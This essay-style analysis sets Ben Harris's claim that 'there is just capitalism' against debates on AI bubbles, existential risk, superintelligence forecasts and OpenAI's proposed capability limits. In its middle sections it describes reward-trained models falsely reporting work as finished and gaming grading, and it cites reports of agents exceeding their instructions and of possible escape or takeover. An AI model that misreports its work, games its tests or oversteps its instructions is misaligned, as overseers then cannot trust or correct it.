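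The Bank of England had similar worries about borrowing. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that this made trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread.

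Share prices would fall if investors found that the software was useless, but also if it was useful and they had paid too much. Suppose an AI company makes a steady profit of $5 billion a year. At a price of $250 billion, its shareholders earn 2% a year. If they want 5%, the price has to fall 60%, to $100 billion, even if customers keep using the same product. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value in the dot-com crash, while its sales kept rising.

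In *What kind of AI bubble are we in?*, Carrigan quotes the scholar Dave Karpf on three explanations of that crash: too many bad start-ups, unrealistic capital spending, and overcomplicated finance. Altman prefers the first, and sees OpenAI as a company that will survive as Amazon did. Harris's account is also about bad start-ups, but he counts OpenAI among them. In late 2026, people worried mostly about capital spending and finance, both of which can go badly wrong even when the product is good.

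Customers' behaviour is a better guide than share prices to whether AI software is worth its price, provided that customers pay enough to cover the cost of what they use. Price cuts helped OpenAI's revenue recover in the third quarter, but some of its customers may leave when the discounts end. According to New Left Review, AI companies are keeping prices artificially low until customers find it too hard to leave. Anthropic's customers are better evidence that the software is worth its cost, because they already pay for nearly all of what they use.

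## Superintelligence, existential risk and capitalism

Harris's best-known remark about superintelligence comes from *Palo Alto*. The technology journalist Steven Levy quoted it in his WIRED article *A Native Son of Palo Alto Thinks His Hometown Will Kill Us All* (2023). Harris denies that a superintelligence is emerging and writes, "There is just capitalism." Kamiya's review, as Business Standard ran it, describes capitalism itself as an amoral "superintelligence". The two versions mean much the same thing. Harris thinks that if something more powerful than any individual seems to be steering Silicon Valley, it is the search for profit.

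He uses a similar sentence elsewhere in the book. Burns (2023), in *A reckoning for Silicon Valley*, quotes Harris as saying that the impersonal force behind this period of history "isn't fate or human nature; it's capitalism". In both places Harris replaces a grand explanation of events with capitalism. He was writing about what drives Silicon Valley, not replying to AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

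### What the passage supports

Harris states only that no superintelligence is emerging now. A reader could also take the passage to mean that nobody can ever build one, or that talk of one distracts people from the system that already directs their lives. His statement was a fair description of early 2023, but it doesn't establish what engineers might build later.

The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He says that nobody knows how to create such a machine, and that building one would take many more technical breakthroughs. But even he says we don't know whether it can be done, not that it's impossible.

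The claim about distraction is closer to Harris's outlook. He told Olunkwa that forgetfulness is one of California's main exports because companies sell new products by presenting the future as infinite, and he cited AI as a current example. But he was complaining that people had forgotten earlier language software, and he didn't mention warnings of catastrophe.

Other critics on the left make the distraction argument directly. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, says that the choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Cosmonaut's *A Thesis on the History of the 21st Century* (2026) accuses Silicon Valley's rich of presenting their local concerns as global existential issues. Its targets include *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky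 and Nate Soares, which it criticises for relying on parables and metaphor instead of analysis.

Harris could hardly make either complaint, because Kamiya accused him of treating merely metaphorical links to capitalism as part of its structure, and *Palo Alto* argues that what happens in one rich suburb affects the whole world.

### The catastrophe Harris did describe

Harris does fear for human survival, but his concern is damage to the climate and the natural world. He told Olunkwa that capitalism is less than 200 years old and "both exhausting and uncontrollable", and that he didn't think anyone believed we had another 200 years left. Asked about technological answers to climate change in 48 Hills' *The ugly side of Silicon Valley* (2023), he said capitalism can't solve the problems it has created. He dismissed electric SUVs and "metal trees" that remove carbon from the air.

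The book ends with a proposal, based on the same fear, to return Stanford's land to the Muwékma Ohlone, the Indigenous people of the area. In a passage quoted in The Nation's review, Harris argues that people need space to develop other ways of producing things if "the creatures of the earth are to have a medium-term chance".

He also told Olunkwa that American controls on the export of advanced chips to China were belligerent, and that it frightened him to see one country hold back another's development during a world crisis. Supporters often defend such controls as a way to stay ahead in AI. Harris has made no known statement about existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

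### Capitalism and uncontrolled AI

The comparison between capitalism and a runaway machine is older than Harris's book. In 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology executives imagine AI pursuing a goal at any cost because their own companies behave that way. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, accepts that corporations and future superintelligences are both "non-human optimizers", processes that push towards a goal without sharing the full range of human values. It gives the example of Facebook, whose staff all know that people enjoy friendships offline, though the company has no incentive to act on this. But it warns against taking the comparison too far.

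The likeness is clearest in how each process selects behaviour. A manager who wants to pay workers more may lose customers to a cheaper competitor, and investors will then prefer the competitor. Over time, the managers who remain are mostly those who cut costs, whether or not they want low wages. When developers train an AI model by reward, they score its attempts at a task and adjust it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If falsely reporting that the work is finished scores as well as finishing it, the model may learn to make false reports, even if the developers didn't want it to.

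Harris gives only part of this account for capitalism. Burns complains that *Palo Alto* treats people as pawns in a capitalist game but says little about the game's rules.

An important difference is that capitalism has to work through people. Harris says in his summary of *Palo Alto* for the Next Big Idea Club that we can reach the impersonal forces of history only through people and their actions. The Nation quotes him as writing that people aren't puppets, and that "to pull a person is to create the conditions for rebellion". Workers can strike, and engineers can refuse to build a weapon. A capable AI system could do the work without them, and a company with no employees would have nobody to strike. When Olunkwa remarked that corporations no longer want to be collections of people, Harris joked, "Yeah, right down at zero employees."

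Harris writes that capitalist technology won't solve exploitation and minority rule, because "That's what it's for." On this view, the system works well for its owners, who have little reason to change it. By contrast, even a selfish owner has a reason to prevent an AI from pursuing goals its makers never intended, because such an AI would fail its owners as well.

The economist Glen Weyl uses the word "superintelligence" more broadly than either side. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective systems. Capitalism would easily qualify in that sense. But neither Weyl's usage nor Harris's sentence helps answer whether a single AI system could outwit the people running it.

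### Commercial pressure and loss of control

In this sentence, Harris writes as if people had to choose between worrying about capitalism and worrying about superintelligence. But commercial pressure could be why companies lose control of AI.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, described part of the danger at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) is one of several reports that year of agents exceeding their instructions. These incidents show that agents can act against their developers' wishes before anyone has built a superintelligence,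 though not that a takeover is likely.

A company has a reason to keep rewarding an AI for its test scores, because automatic tests are cheaper than expert checks. Suppose an expert needs an hour, at $100, to check whether an AI's work is useful, while an automatic test costs one cent. Checking a million attempts would cost $100 million with experts and $10,000 with the test. The expert checks would also take much longer, so a competitor might release its model first. These figures are invented, but Harris describes this incentive throughout *Palo Alto*.

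The same incentive would make a dangerous model hard to switch off. An AI capable enough to threaten people would probably be its company's most valuable asset, so managers would have a strong reason to explain away early signs of trouble.

But capitalism can't be the whole cause. A government laboratory would also find scores cheaper than experts, and a military one might be in as much of a hurry as a company. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier (2026) argues for treating the two kinds of problem separately. He wants companies to pay the environmental costs of AI, governments to tax and redistribute profits, and regulators to enforce antitrust law. With these measures, developers would still need to learn how to reward real help. Stricter antitrust enforcement might make the race worse by adding competitors, though higher costs could slow it.

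Solving the technical problem would not remove the political one. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick argues that AI could gradually destroy liberal democracy while working exactly as intended, because it would strengthen the existing concentration of capital. Humans would still control the machines, but most people would have no share in that control. His argument is closer to Harris's politics than Christiano's warning is, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

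### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters have recently brought forward their dates for superhuman AI, but they still disagree by more than a decade. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its forecasters all expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) that another group, Sentinel, had moved its date from 2031 to about 2028.

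The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), is more cautious. He sees about a 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

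Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can take over AI research. Newport points out that the idea of machines designing better machines goes back to the 1960s, and thinks AI labs use it to avoid explaining how they would build a superintelligence. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* similarly says that Vernor Vinge, in his 1993 essay on the Singularity, a supposed moment of runaway technological change, was certain about the result but very vague about the steps.

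The idea now has some evidence behind it. The AI Futures Project bases its new dates mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. The estimate doesn't show that AI can do the research alone, since human researchers may still be choosing the problems and spotting the mistakes. But it partly answers Newport's charge that the laboratories are merely repeating an old story.

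Rapid progress in the laboratory may also take a long time to affect people outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that inventions matter only once people turn them into applications and organisations adopt them, and that each stage has its own speed limit. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but still expect human and organisational change to determine the pace. Slow adoption would give governments and companies time to respond to job losses, but would offer less protection against an agent that escapes from the laboratory that built it.

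None of these forecasts refutes what Harris wrote in 2023, but they make it risky to repeat his sentence as a prediction. An unlikely event can deserve attention if enough is at stake, as with the long shots that venture capitalists back. If AI that surpasses every expert has a 20% chance of arriving before 2029, and people then have a 10% chance of losing control of it, the chance of both is 2%. The 10% figure is only an illustration, but 2% would be a very high risk for a catastrophe affecting everyone.

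### The case for financial and social harms

In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, an essay on the LPE Project blog, Matthew U. Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, argues that the most likely crisis will come from people overestimating AI. A crash would hurt workers through their jobs and retirement savings. It could happen even if AI eventually transforms the economy, because many data centre loans fall due within a few years.

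Scherer also rejects the industry's forecasts for a strategic reason. He argues that politicians who accept that an AI revolution is imminent will debate only its consequences, on the industry's terms. His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, whose staff asked ChatGPT to estimate how many jobs AI might replace and published its answer of up to 97 million. Sanders later warned the Senate that superintelligent AI might threaten the human race, and met Yudkowsky.

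The ChatGPT figure was embarrassing, but Sanders is a poor example of someone distracted by talk of superintelligence. He still campaigns on jobs, and by Scherer's own account he supports a moratorium on building data centres. Such a moratorium would restrain the spending that worries Scherer and slow the training of the models that worry Yudkowsky.

Scherer's financial argument is stronger than his technical one. He says that language models only predict what a user expects to hear, so he considers fears of mass unemployment as speculative as fears of extinction. He cites a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19% slower, but coding agents have improved greatly since then. As he says, his argument about debt doesn't depend on these technical claims. Regulators can limit risky lending without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

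### Warnings from AI companies

It is reasonable to suspect a company's motives when it warns about its own product. Harris counted artificial general intelligence among the exciting stories that Silicon Valley tells investors, and warnings that the technology is dangerous also present it as powerful. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. If governments believe this, they may leave the companies in charge.

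But salesmanship can't explain all the warnings. Yudkowsky wants less AI development, which someone selling AI would be unlikely to want. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023, said at the Toronto lectures that we don't know how to keep superintelligence under control. Some people inside the industry evidently believe the warnings too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* calls it a scandal that the Singularity still shapes debate, but it also says that many of the people who built and funded generative AI believed in the Singularity and based their business strategies on it. They could be sincere and still be wrong or make a profit.

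On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

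Keeping to a limit while a competitor was ahead would be much better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than publishing a proposal, which requires very little sacrifice. By Harris's reasoning, Altman's personal sincerity hardly matters, because investors can move their money from a company that holds back to one that doesn't. That is a good argument for limits that bind every company and are enforced by someone other than the companies.

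OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure, but it has problems of its own. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Harris used the word "predictive" to make these models sound less impressive, but OpenAI now suggests using their skill at prediction to decide when they need stronger safeguards.

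Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He added that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding high scores. Christiano had warned about the effects of such rewards weeks earlier.
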